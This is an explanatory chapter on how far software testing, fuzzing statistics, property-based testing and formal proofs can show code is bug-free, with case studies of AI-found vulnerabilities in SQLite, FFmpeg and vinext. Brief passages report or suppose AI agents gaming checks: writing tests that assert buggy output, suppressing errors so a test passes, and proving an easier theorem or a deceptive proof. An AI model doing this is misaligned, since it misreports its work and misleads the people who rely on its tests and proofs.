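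Fixing the size causes a further problem in studies of whether a suite catches one particular bug. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests exposed the bug. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because so few suites of that size miss the bug, the correlation between mutation score and success can't exceed about 0.56, however closely the two are related. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues use this limit to explain why Papadakis and colleagues found in 2018 that mutation scores hardly predicted success once size was fixed. This objection applies less to the 2014 study of random suites, which counted many mutants instead of recording whether a suite caught one bug.

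They then ran their own experiment on 231 real bugs from Java projects. For each bug, they built test suites by picking from the developers' tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new. They built other suites by keeping only tests that killed a new mutant, and a third set purely at random. With the same number of tests, the suites chosen by coverage caught more bugs than the random ones and at least as many as those chosen by mutants.

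But a suite soon covers everything the available tests can reach, and coverage then gives no reason to add another test. Mutants still do, and the best results came from choosing tests by coverage first and then by mutants. The researchers also removed tests from suites that had caught a bug. Many of the smaller suites no longer caught it when the researchers kept coverage constant, but most still did when they kept the mutation score constant instead.

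Coverage is therefore a good guide to where to add the next test, but suites with equal coverage can differ in whether they catch a real bug. The experiment doesn't show how often a fully covered program still has bugs, because it used only bugs that somebody had already found and written a test for.

### SQLite

*How SQLite Is Tested* reports that SQLite, a widely used database engine, has 590 times as much test code as program code, and that its tests achieve 100% branch coverage and 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) on the core of the program. SQLite's developers say that full coverage gives them confidence that changing one part of the code won't have unintended effects elsewhere, which is a more modest claim than that the code has no bugs.

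The developers also warn that aiming for full MC/DC can make a program easier to attack. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should never arise. If a situation can't arise, no test can make its check come out both true and false, so coverage stays below 100%. A team that insists on 100% has a reason to leave such checks out, and an attacker may then find an input that causes a situation the programmers thought impossible. SQLite keeps these checks and labels them as conditions that should always or never hold.

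AI-assisted work has since found flaws that all this testing missed. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that in October 2024 a Google AI agent called Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. The developers fixed it the same day. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw was in an unreleased version and that Google's researchers had tried and failed to find it by fuzzing.

The second flaw the agent found affected every SQLite version before 3.50.2. The Hacker News (2025) quotes SQLite as explaining that an attacker able to insert database commands could cause an integer overflow that made the program read past the end of an array. Google said that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they might have been about to use it.

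Both finds are consistent with SQLite's coverage figure. The figure excludes extensions, so a flaw in one of them doesn't contradict it. A line in the core can pass millions of tests and still overflow on a larger number than any of them used. The earlier midpoint function has the same weakness. It contains no conditions, so a single test with small numbers gives it full coverage of every kind.

### Five million runs of a faulty line

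Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to read and write video. According to the report, automated testing tools had run the vulnerable line five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic was promoting its model, but its technical account explains how the tools could have missed the vulnerability.

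A video frame consists of one or more parts called slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, where 65,535 means "no slice yet" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but in a file made with tens of thousands of slices per frame, a real slice can get the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

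The number of runs hardly matters if none of them uses enough slices. Statement coverage records the line as covered after one run, and the next five million runs do not change the figure. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic ran the model on FFmpeg several hundred times, at a cost of about $10,000, and found several other vulnerabilities. In June 2026, the security company depthfirst published *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, which reports 21 more, including one that had been in the code since 2003. Depthfirst's AI agent used publicly available models, cost about $1,000 to run, and produced an input to trigger each flaw. The company was testing its own product, and the report doesn't establish that Anthropic had examined the same files.

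At least four of the 21 resemble the bug in the averaging function. In one, FFmpeg subtracts 4 from the stated size of a block of data without checking that the size is at least 4. If the size is 0, the result wraps round to about 4 billion. In another, it subtracts 1 from the length of text that may be empty. Any test with an ordinary file of the right type could run these lines and pass. Some of the 21 may be in code that no test had run, which a coverage report would have shown.

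### When an AI writes the tests

A programmer can ask the AI model that wrote the delivery function to write the tests too. If the model bases them on the shop's rules, the test for a member with a 25 kg parcel will check for a $10 charge and fail, exposing the bug. But the model may instead run the function, get $0, and write a test that checks for $0. The suite can then reach full path coverage and pass every test while the bug remains.

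A test that expects the wrong answer also makes the bug harder to remove. When somebody corrects the function, the test fails, and it looks as if the correction broke something. Mutation testing doesn't help, because such a test detects changes to the code just as well as one that expects the right answer.

Tests that record what a program currently does can detect accidental changes, but they are no evidence that the program is correct. To provide that evidence, tests must take their expected results from the specification. Even then, a model that misread the shop's rules when writing the code may misread them the same way when writing the tests. People make this mistake too, which is one reason to have someone else write the tests.

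Independent tests are safer, but a model can still write faulty code that passes them. Zhang and colleagues found such patches after DARPA's contest. Those patches were meant to fix vulnerabilities, so faults could be more or less common in routine changes.

An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to build all of vinext, a replacement for the web framework Next.js, in a week for about $1,100. The model had tests to pass, most of which checked that features worked as they should. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, report that an AI security agent from their company, Hacktron, then produced 45 findings. They confirmed 24 by hand, including a few with little or no practical effect.

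The worst flaw could give one user another user's login. vinext could store a user's details in an object that all requests shared. If a second request arrived before the first had finished, it overwrote those details, and the first user could receive the second user's data. The tests passed because they sent only one request at a time.

Another flaw was in how vinext stored responses for reuse. It labelled each response with the web address and the content of the request, but not with the user's identity. If one user loaded a private profile page, the next user to request the same address could get the first user's profile. A test with a single user would miss this flaw too. Next.js handles this case correctly, but vinext was new code, and the tests did not check for it.

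Hacktron sells the agent that found these flaws, and a single project can't show how common they are in AI-written code. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say first versions written by people are just as fragile.

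## What follows when fuzzing finds nothing?

People and AI models who write tests can only pick inputs they think of, which is why vinext's tests sent one request at a time. Fuzzing leaves the choice to a machine, which may also generate malformed inputs (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*). Google has fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines since late 2016, and by 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). Eventually a fuzzer stops finding bugs, and the program's owner has to decide what to conclude.

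### The fuzzing loop

Many widely used fuzzers, such as AFL and LibFuzzer, are coverage-guided, which means that they use the code each run reaches to decide what to try next. The loop goes like this:

1. Somebody supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds, such as small image files for a program that reads images.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by changing a byte or deleting a block.
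3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches the run takes.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
5. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, or took a known branch many more times than before, the fuzzer adds the input to its seeds. Otherwise it throws the input away.
6. It goes back to step 2.

A fuzzer can get past input checks in far fewer tries if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a program accepts a file only if it starts with the letters GIF8, and checks them one at a time. Four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer can start from AAAA and replace one random byte per run. About one run in 1,024 puts a G first. That input passes the first check and reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. If it then works from GAAA, it needs about another 1,024 runs to find the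 I, and about 4,100 runs in total to find all four letters.

### What a fuzzer counts as a failure

A fuzzer generates too many inputs for anyone to specify the correct output for each, so it usually detects bugs by watching for crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash. If a C program reads one byte past the end of an array, it normally gets whatever is there and continues. Developers therefore compile the program with a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which checks each memory access and stops the program if the access falls outside the memory it may use. The fuzzer records this as a crash.

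A missing permission check produces no crash or memory error. If a server lets any user delete any account, it deletes the account and reports success whether the request comes from an attacker or the account's owner, and the fuzzer moves on to the next input. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same point about privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights that the owner never granted. A fuzzer can carry out such an attack by accident and not flag it unless somebody has built a detector for it.

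A fuzzer with a crash oracle could also run the overflowing midpoint function, the undercharging delivery function or the weak hashing code forever without reporting anything. A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about the kinds of failure its oracle detects.

### A billion runs without a failure

Even for crashes, somebody has to decide how much fuzzing is enough. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer can be used in certifying the security of medical devices. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was sufficient or how much risk was acceptable, so the individual security researcher decided, mostly from experience.

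Simple statistics can do a little better. Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any rate above 3/n, fewer than one campaign in twenty would complete n runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

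After a billion clean runs, which take 28 hours at 10,000 runs a second, the failure rate is below about 3 in a billion. A service that handles ten billion similar requests a day could still fail 30 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a trillion would take three trillion clean runs, or nine and a half years at the same speed.

The bound also never reaches zero. *STADS*, in which Marcel Böhme proposed estimating the chance of new behaviour, cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that no amount of fuzzing justifies any degree of confidence that a program has no vulnerability. The 3/n rule is consistent with that argument because it limits how often the program fails without ruling out failure.

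A more serious limitation is that p is the failure rate on inputs the fuzzer generates, and these may be very different from the inputs the program later receives. The midpoint function, for example, fails on about half of all random pairs but never on short lists.

The difference matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose debugging code left in a server gives full control to anyone who sends one particular 8-byte number. A random 8-byte number matches about once in 1.8 × 10^19 tries, so a billion random runs have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it. If the server compares the whole number in one step, coverage feedback doesn't help, because a nearly correct guess takes the same branch as any other wrong guess. An attacker who has read the code can get in on the first try, even though the failure rate on random inputs is below 3 in a billion.

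The old FFmpeg flaw was similar. If we treat the five million runs of the faulty line as independent, the failure rate was below about one in 1.7 million, which was probably true for the files the fuzzing tools generated. But an attacker would deliberately build a file with enough slices to trigger the flaw.

### Estimating the chance of new behaviour

*STADS* compares fuzzing with an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. The ecologist identifies the species in a sample and wants to know how many the sample missed. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is what the program does with that input, such as the path the program takes through the code and whether it crashes.

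The chance that the next input shows a behaviour not seen before is roughly

f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. Suppose that, of 1,000 inputs, 700 take one path, 250 another, 45 another and 2 another, while the last 3 inputs each take a path of their own. Then f₁ is 3, and the next input has about a 0.3% chance of taking a new path.

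We can see why by removing each input in turn and checking whether any of the other 999 took the same path. Three of the inputs each took a path that no other input took, so each would have counted as a discovery if it had come last. The formula is called the Good-Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

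If no input has crashed the program so far, a crash would be a new behaviour. The chance that the next input causes one therefore can't be higher than the chance of new behaviour in general. *STADS* applies this to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, with AFL and AddressSanitizer:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
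| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Crashes | none | none |

For crashes alone, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper bound than the path count. After 24 hours, it puts the crash rate below about one in 42 million, compared with one in 1.3 million. But the 3/n rule assumes that later inputs will be like earlier ones, and the path count shows whether that is plausible. After 12 hours, the fuzzer was still finding a new path every minute and a half, and each one became a seed that changed what it generated next.

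*STADS* uses Chao's formula for unseen species, which can also estimate how many bugs reviewers have missed. It estimates that after 12 hours AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours 98%. Böhme suggests that someone might reasonably stop fuzzing at that point. The 98% implies a total of about 5,200 paths, which was too low. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, but still no crashes.

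All these figures cover only the inputs that AFL can produce by mutating its seeds. The estimate excludes code that those inputs can't reach, and a fuzzer can't find bugs there, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023). A campaign could find every reachable path and still never run half of the program.

### Estimates for a fuzzer that adapts

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. In the GIF8 example, a mutation changes only one byte, so no mutation of AAAA can complete the header. Once the fuzzer has reached GIFA, about one in 1,024 mutations of it does. The earlier counts no longer reflect the inputs the fuzzer is generating, and the resulting error is called adaptive bias.

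A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing makes a program look safer than it is. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in a coverage-guided campaign. An engineer who uses one of these estimators and stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer.

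They proposed two kinds of correction. A "reset" estimator counts only the behaviours seen since the fuzzer added its last seed, or its last few. The "mean local" estimator counts separately for each seed and averages the results according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. In their experiments the mean local estimator did best, while the reset estimator sometimes still gave figures that were too low.

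Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address the opposite error, an estimate of residual risk that is too high. Researchers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and a single run can reach a thousand new pieces at once. In their example, 4 pieces have been seen exactly once after 99 runs. The hundredth run enters an unvisited part of the program and raises that number to 1,021, so the estimated "probability" is 1,021 / 100, or about 10. They propose counting the runs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once. There are 3 such runs, so the estimate is 3 / 100, or 3%.

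On eight real programs with random fuzzing, this cut the median error to about a fifth. Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the actual chance of hitting a bug, using four programs with bugs a fuzzer could find within a day. On average, the new estimates were still roughly 40 to 350 times too high, compared with 125 to 3,600 times for Good-Turing. Both overestimate the chance because most new code contains no bug. An estimate that is too high wastes computing time but doesn't create false confidence.

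Nobody yet knows when the estimates become reliable for coverage-guided fuzzing. One proposal is to wait until the number of behaviours seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs in which all code is known to be reachable. After 24 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, 95 paths had turned up once and 42 twice, so by this rule it was too early to trust the estimate, which turned out to be too low.

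### Each new bug costs more than the last

If a fuzzing campaign has found nothing for a month, its owner could add more machines. Böhme and Falk studied the effect of adding machines, using over four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

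Suppose a program has one bug that a fuzzer triggers once in a million runs, another once in ten million, another once in a hundred million, and so on. Ten million runs will probably find the first two. Finding the third takes about a hundred million runs, and the fourth about a billion. With ten times as many machines, the fuzzer finds the same bugs ten times faster, but it finds only about one more bug in the same time.

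Böhme and Falk modeled larger fleets rather than running them, treating a campaign on twice the machines as the original campaign at twice the speed. This ignores coordination overhead, so it makes extra machines look more useful than they are. Coverage seems to behave similarly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

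This is partly reassuring for a defender. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing for a month on 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. They estimate that an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more, and few attackers have that many machines. But the estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same fuzzer and setup, and changing the seeds or the method is much cheaper than buying a hundred times the hardware.

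### Is a clean campaign evidence about undiscovered flaws?

Spring argues that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, it is unclear what anyone should believe about how many remain. He says fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about them, for the same two practical reasons that he objects to capture-recapture.

The difficulty of matching crashes doesn't affect the Good-Turing estimate, which needs only one campaign and no crashes. It counts paths, which the fuzzer can tell apart automatically. Lack of independence is still a problem, since adaptive bias is a form of it, but researchers can measure and partly correct that bias. Spring also asked a different question. The Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input reveals something new, and it could be very low even for a program with a thousand vulnerabilities if each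 needs a sufficiently unusual input.

Böhme quotes an older objection to extrapolating from tests, which John Rushby made in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical systems behave continuously, so a bridge that holds ten tonnes and twelve will also hold eleven. Because software is discontinuous, a program can work on inputs 19 and 21 but fail on 20, so tests give little reason to expect anything of untested cases.

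Böhme replies that the statistical methods don't assume continuity, or anything else about how many behaviours there are or how likely each one is. It is easy to write a program with a branch that random inputs will practically never take, but he says typical programs don't look like that, and the estimators performed well in experiments.

The reply about continuity seems right. The reply about typical programs works for accidental failures, since a behaviour that very few inputs trigger will rarely occur by chance. It doesn't work for security, because an attacker looks for the branches that random inputs never take and needs to find only one.

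Still, a clean fuzzing result is some evidence that a flaw is absent, so "little to no" evidence is too strong. In DARPA's contest, plain fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. If a similar campaign on similar code would find the same share, a clean result multiplies the odds that a given flaw is present by 29/63, or 0.46. That is about as strong as a clean verdict from the earlier examples' reviewer with 60% recall. The multiplier is close to 0 for a memory error that many inputs trigger and close to 1 for a missing permission check.

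### Serious flaws in software fuzzed for years

A long fuzzing campaign that finds nothing can still miss serious flaws that a different kind of search may find. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source software, and in February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that it had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, all validated by people or further checks. Some were in projects that had been fuzzed for years, using millions of hours of processor time, and some had gone unnoticed for decades.

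The model worked on a simulated computer with the projects' code and standard tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and tools like AddressSanitizer make it easy to confirm. The 500 are therefore mostly flaws that a fuzzer would have detected if it had generated the right input. The search was not designed to count logic errors such as missing permission checks.

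Three examples show how fuzzing had missed them:

- In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and got nowhere with either. It then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.
- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing failed again. The model searched for a C function that joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits, and found a place where it didn't. Existing fuzzers had rarely run that line because so many conditions had to hold first.
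- CGIF, a library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. The compression method builds a table of repeated patterns, and when the table fills up it inserts a special "clear" marker. An image that makes this happen can come out larger than it went in and overflow the memory set aside for it.

The OpenSC flaw was in code that fuzzers seldom reached, so a coverage report with run counts would have given a hint of the problem. Such a report wouldn't have helped with the flaw in the CGIF library. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests covering every line and branch could still miss it, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. A fuzzer would have to hit that sequence by chance, whereas the model built the input directly, based on how the compression works.

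Anthropic was announcing a new product and didn't report how many of the 500 flaws were in heavily fuzzed projects or how many projects the model searched without success. Its post therefore doesn't show how often long-fuzzed software turns out to be flawed. But a few confirmed cases are enough to show that years of fuzzing don't rule out serious memory errors, the kind of flaw fuzzing is best at finding. The cases also fit what Böhme and Falk found about adding machines, since a different method found a lot where more machines would have found little.

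### Testing stated properties

Property-based testing keeps the generated inputs but replaces the crash oracle. The programmer states something that should be true for every input of a given kind, and a tool looks for an input that makes it false. Here is such a test for the delivery function, written with Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(booleans(), booleans(), integers(21, 100))
def test_surcharge(member, coupon, weight):
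    light = delivery(member, coupon, 5)
    heavy = delivery(member, coupon, weight)
    assert heavy == light + 10
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate customers with and without memberships and coupons, and parcels from 21 to 100 kg. The last line states the shop's rule that a heavy parcel costs $10 extra. The code breaks this rule for any customer with a membership or a coupon, so Hypothesis finds the bug almost at once. A test that only checks for crashes would never find it. The same method can reveal a missing permission check. The test creates two random users, has one request the other's records, and requires the server to refuse.

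A property-based test can miss bugs if its property is too weak. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the method with a sorting function and the property that no item in the result is larger than the next. Every correctly sorted list has this property, but a function that always returned an empty list would also pass. A complete specification would also require the result to contain the same items as the input.

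Writing properties takes effort, so researchers built an AI agent to do it. The agent reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. It then considers whether a failing test is due to a fault in the code or in the test, and whether a passing test checks anything useful. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent noticed and removed the wrapper, and the test then failed and exposed a real bug.

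Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on over 100 popular packages. The researchers picked 50 to check by hand and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs and 16 (32%) to be both real and worth reporting. When the model scored all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were real. These figures measure precision, not recall, so they don't show what it means when the agent finds nothing. Newer models have also replaced Opus 4.1 since then.

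One of the bugs was in NumPy, a library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers, sometimes returned negative ones. The agent found this by testing whether the function's outputs were always positive. The cause was a calculation that lost nearly all its accuracy to rounding, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. An ordinary fuzzer would have missed the bug because a negative number doesn't crash anything.

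The agent also reported that the Easter function in the dateutil package returned dates that were not Sundays for some years under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendar systems. Only they could decide what the function was supposed to return, even though the property seemed safe to test because Easter always falls on a Sunday. If an agent instead misread a specification and tested a property that the faulty code satisfies, it would report nothing.

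Even with the right property, a passing test checks only a sample of inputs. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and assuming they are independent, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. More runs lower that figure, but an attacker may still find an input that was not tested, so some tools try to prove the same property for every input.

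## What does a formal proof about code guarantee?

A formal proof covers every input at once, including those an attacker would choose. It reasons from the program's text, as the short argument for the corrected midpoint function did, but its author writes each step in a language strict enough for a computer to check. It has four parts:

- The precondition states what must be true when the program starts. For the midpoint function, this is 0 ≤ a ≤ b.
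- The program is the code that the proof is about.
- The postcondition states what will be true when the program finishes. Here, the result is (a + b) / 2, rounded down.
- The derivation is a chain of steps from the precondition to the postcondition, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

Computer scientists write {P} C {Q} to mean that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes. Proving that C finishes requires a separate argument.

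A proof makes the absence of bugs much easier to check, because it is a finite text and a computer can check line by line that it is a valid derivation. Finding the proof may still be extremely hard, just as it was hard to find three cubes that add up to 42. Because of Rice's theorem, no tool can find a proof for every correct program, but the theorem doesn't limit our ability to check a proof once somebody has found it.

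### An array read that stays in bounds

This C function counts the zeros among the first n numbers in an array:

```c
int count_zeros(int *a, int n) {
    int i = 0, zeros = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] == 0)
            zeros = zeros + 1;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return zeros;
}
```

C doesn't check array indexes. If the array has len elements, numbered from 0, and the program reads a[i] when i is len, it reads whatever follows the array in memory. The precondition is that n is at most len. We want to prove that every read is in bounds, meaning that 0 ≤ i < len whenever the program evaluates a[i].

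1. Before the first pass through the loop, i is 0, so i ≥ 0.
2. Suppose i ≥ 0 at the start of some pass. The program has just checked that i < n, and the precondition gives n ≤ len, so i < len. The read is in bounds.
3. The pass then adds 1 to i. Because i was less than n, the new value is at most n, so the addition doesn't overflow and i is still at least 0.
4. The next pass therefore starts with i ≥ 0 too, and the same reasoning applies to every later pass.

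An invariant is a fact that stays true from one pass through the loop to the next, such as i ≥ 0. Much of the work in proving real programs correct is finding the right invariants. This proof is the same length for an array of a billion numbers as for an array of three.

Suppose the programmer had typed i <= n, a common slip. Step 2 then gives only i ≤ len, which allows i = len, one position past the end. The derivation can't continue, and the failed step shows that the problem occurs when the array has exactly n elements. An ordinary test could easily miss this, because the function returns the right count unless the value just past the end happens to be 0.

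The proof covers only the reads. If the function started with zeros = 1, every count would be one too high, but all four steps would still hold. To exclude that bug, the postcondition would have to require that the result equal the number of zeros in positions 0 to n − 1.

### Why the proof's author doesn't matter

Here is the central step of that argument in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs:

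```lean
theorem read_in_bounds (i n len : Nat)
    (test : i < n) (pre : n ≤ len) : i < len :=
  Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le test pre
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement that, for any whole numbers i, n and len, if i < n and n ≤ len, then i < len. The last line is the proof, which applies a fact from Lean's library. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. If an AI model writes an invalid proof, whether by guessing or in an attempt to deceive, the kernel rejects it unless the kernel itself has a bug.

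Mathematicians now rely on proof checkers for proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that it makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

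Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages. Two separately written versions are unlikely to share a bug. Anthropic used two external checkers on the Fermat proof.

An AI agent that can't prove a theorem might also replace it with an easier one, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of the easier theorem. Axiom, a company that used AI agents to verify parts of the OpenVM system, guards against this with the comparator tool. It checks that the agent has proved the theorem it was given.

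### What a person still has to read

The kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one its users need. A person has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and compare it with what the software is supposed to do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

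The reader also has to check which program the theorem is about. Category Labs used the proof assistant Rocq to study the rules that stop users of its Monad system from spending money they need for fees. The work exposed a bug in the design before anyone had written the code. But the proof was about a model of the rules, so the real program could still have contained a mistake. The company later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way as the model.

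Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Its developers don't promise that all three agree, and someone has to go through the Lean statements by hand to check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving. The Ethereum Foundation lists the trusted base for proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the theorem statements and their axioms, a model of how the processor behaves, the tools that translate that model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and any later processing of the results. If one of these is wrong, the software can fail even if the proof is valid.

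### Excluding one class of error

Tools that take less work can rule out one kind of error across a whole program without a full specification. The most common is a type system, which gives each value a kind, such as "whole number" or "text", and rejects code that mixes them wrongly at compile time. The compiler checks every call to the Java midpoint function, so nobody can pass it text.

Rust, which was designed as a safer alternative to C, has a stricter type system. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory and rejects code that might use a block after freeing it. Heelan found this kind of flaw in the Linux file server, which is written in C. But Rust's compiler also rejects some programs that never use freed memory. Programmers have to rewrite them or mark the code as "unsafe", which permits operations the compiler doesn't check.

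The guarantee also doesn't rule out crashes. Rust normally checks array positions while the program runs and stops the program if one is out of range, so an attacker can't read past the end of the array but may still be able to shut the program down.

A sound static analyser accepts the code as it is and raises a warning wherever it can't exclude an error. Suppose an analyser records a range of possible values for each variable, and i is between 0 and 9:

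```c
int j = i;
return items[i - j];
```

The analyser records that j is also between 0 and 9, so it calculates that i − j is between −9 and 9. It warns that the read may be out of bounds, although i − j is always 0. A better analyser would record that i and j are equal, but Rice's theorem means that no analyser can avoid every false alarm without missing some errors.

If a sound analyser raises no warnings about array reads, the program has no out-of-bounds reads, provided the analyser's assumptions hold. If it raises 400 warnings, somebody has to sort through them and may dismiss one that points to a real bug, as Xiong and Zhang's agents did.

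Automatic verifiers used to require expertise to set up. *FM Meets AI* describes add-ons that let AI agents such as Claude Code choose a property to check, run a verifier on the code and interpret the result. An AI reviewer could then support a claim of no bugs with the verifier's output as well as its own reading of the code.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Proofs about whole programs used to take years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the work took twenty years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and six for the C compiler CompCert. AI models at first sped up only parts of the work. An earlier hands-on assessment, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to guide the project.

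In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that language models have removed the need for years of expert effort.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass the fuzzer's input to some of the library's functions. Each such test is an entry point, and the proofs cover 239 of them. The method went roughly like this:

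1. The researchers took a fuzz test and the library it calls as one compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. Claude turned the test into a theorem: on any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that programmers write into code for something that should always be true.)
3. Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in Rocq.
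4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.
5. Where the program had a bug, Claude repaired it and wrote a proof for the new version.

Starting from fuzz tests avoids most of the work of writing specifications, because a fuzz test already defines which functions to call and what counts as a failure. A fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs, while the theorem covers every input below the size limit, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits.

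Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier way to generate specifications automatically. When a model translates a program from Rocq to Lean, a tool uses the original program to generate a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. This works well for translation, but any bug in the original becomes part of the specification. Fuzz tests have less of this problem, because a crash is a failure whatever the existing code does.

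A proof about C code has to assume that the compiler translates the code correctly. Proving the compiled program correct removes that assumption, because the proof is about the instructions that the processor will run. In a zkSecurity project, AI agents write RISC-V code and prove it correct in Lean. zkSecurity traces this way of proving machine code to a 2013 research paper. The approach used to be difficult because it took so much manual work.

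OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Reading all the proofs at one line a second without stopping would take almost six years, so confidence in them has to come from Rocq's kernel.

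The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verification of critical components much cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that in a separate project, an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months.

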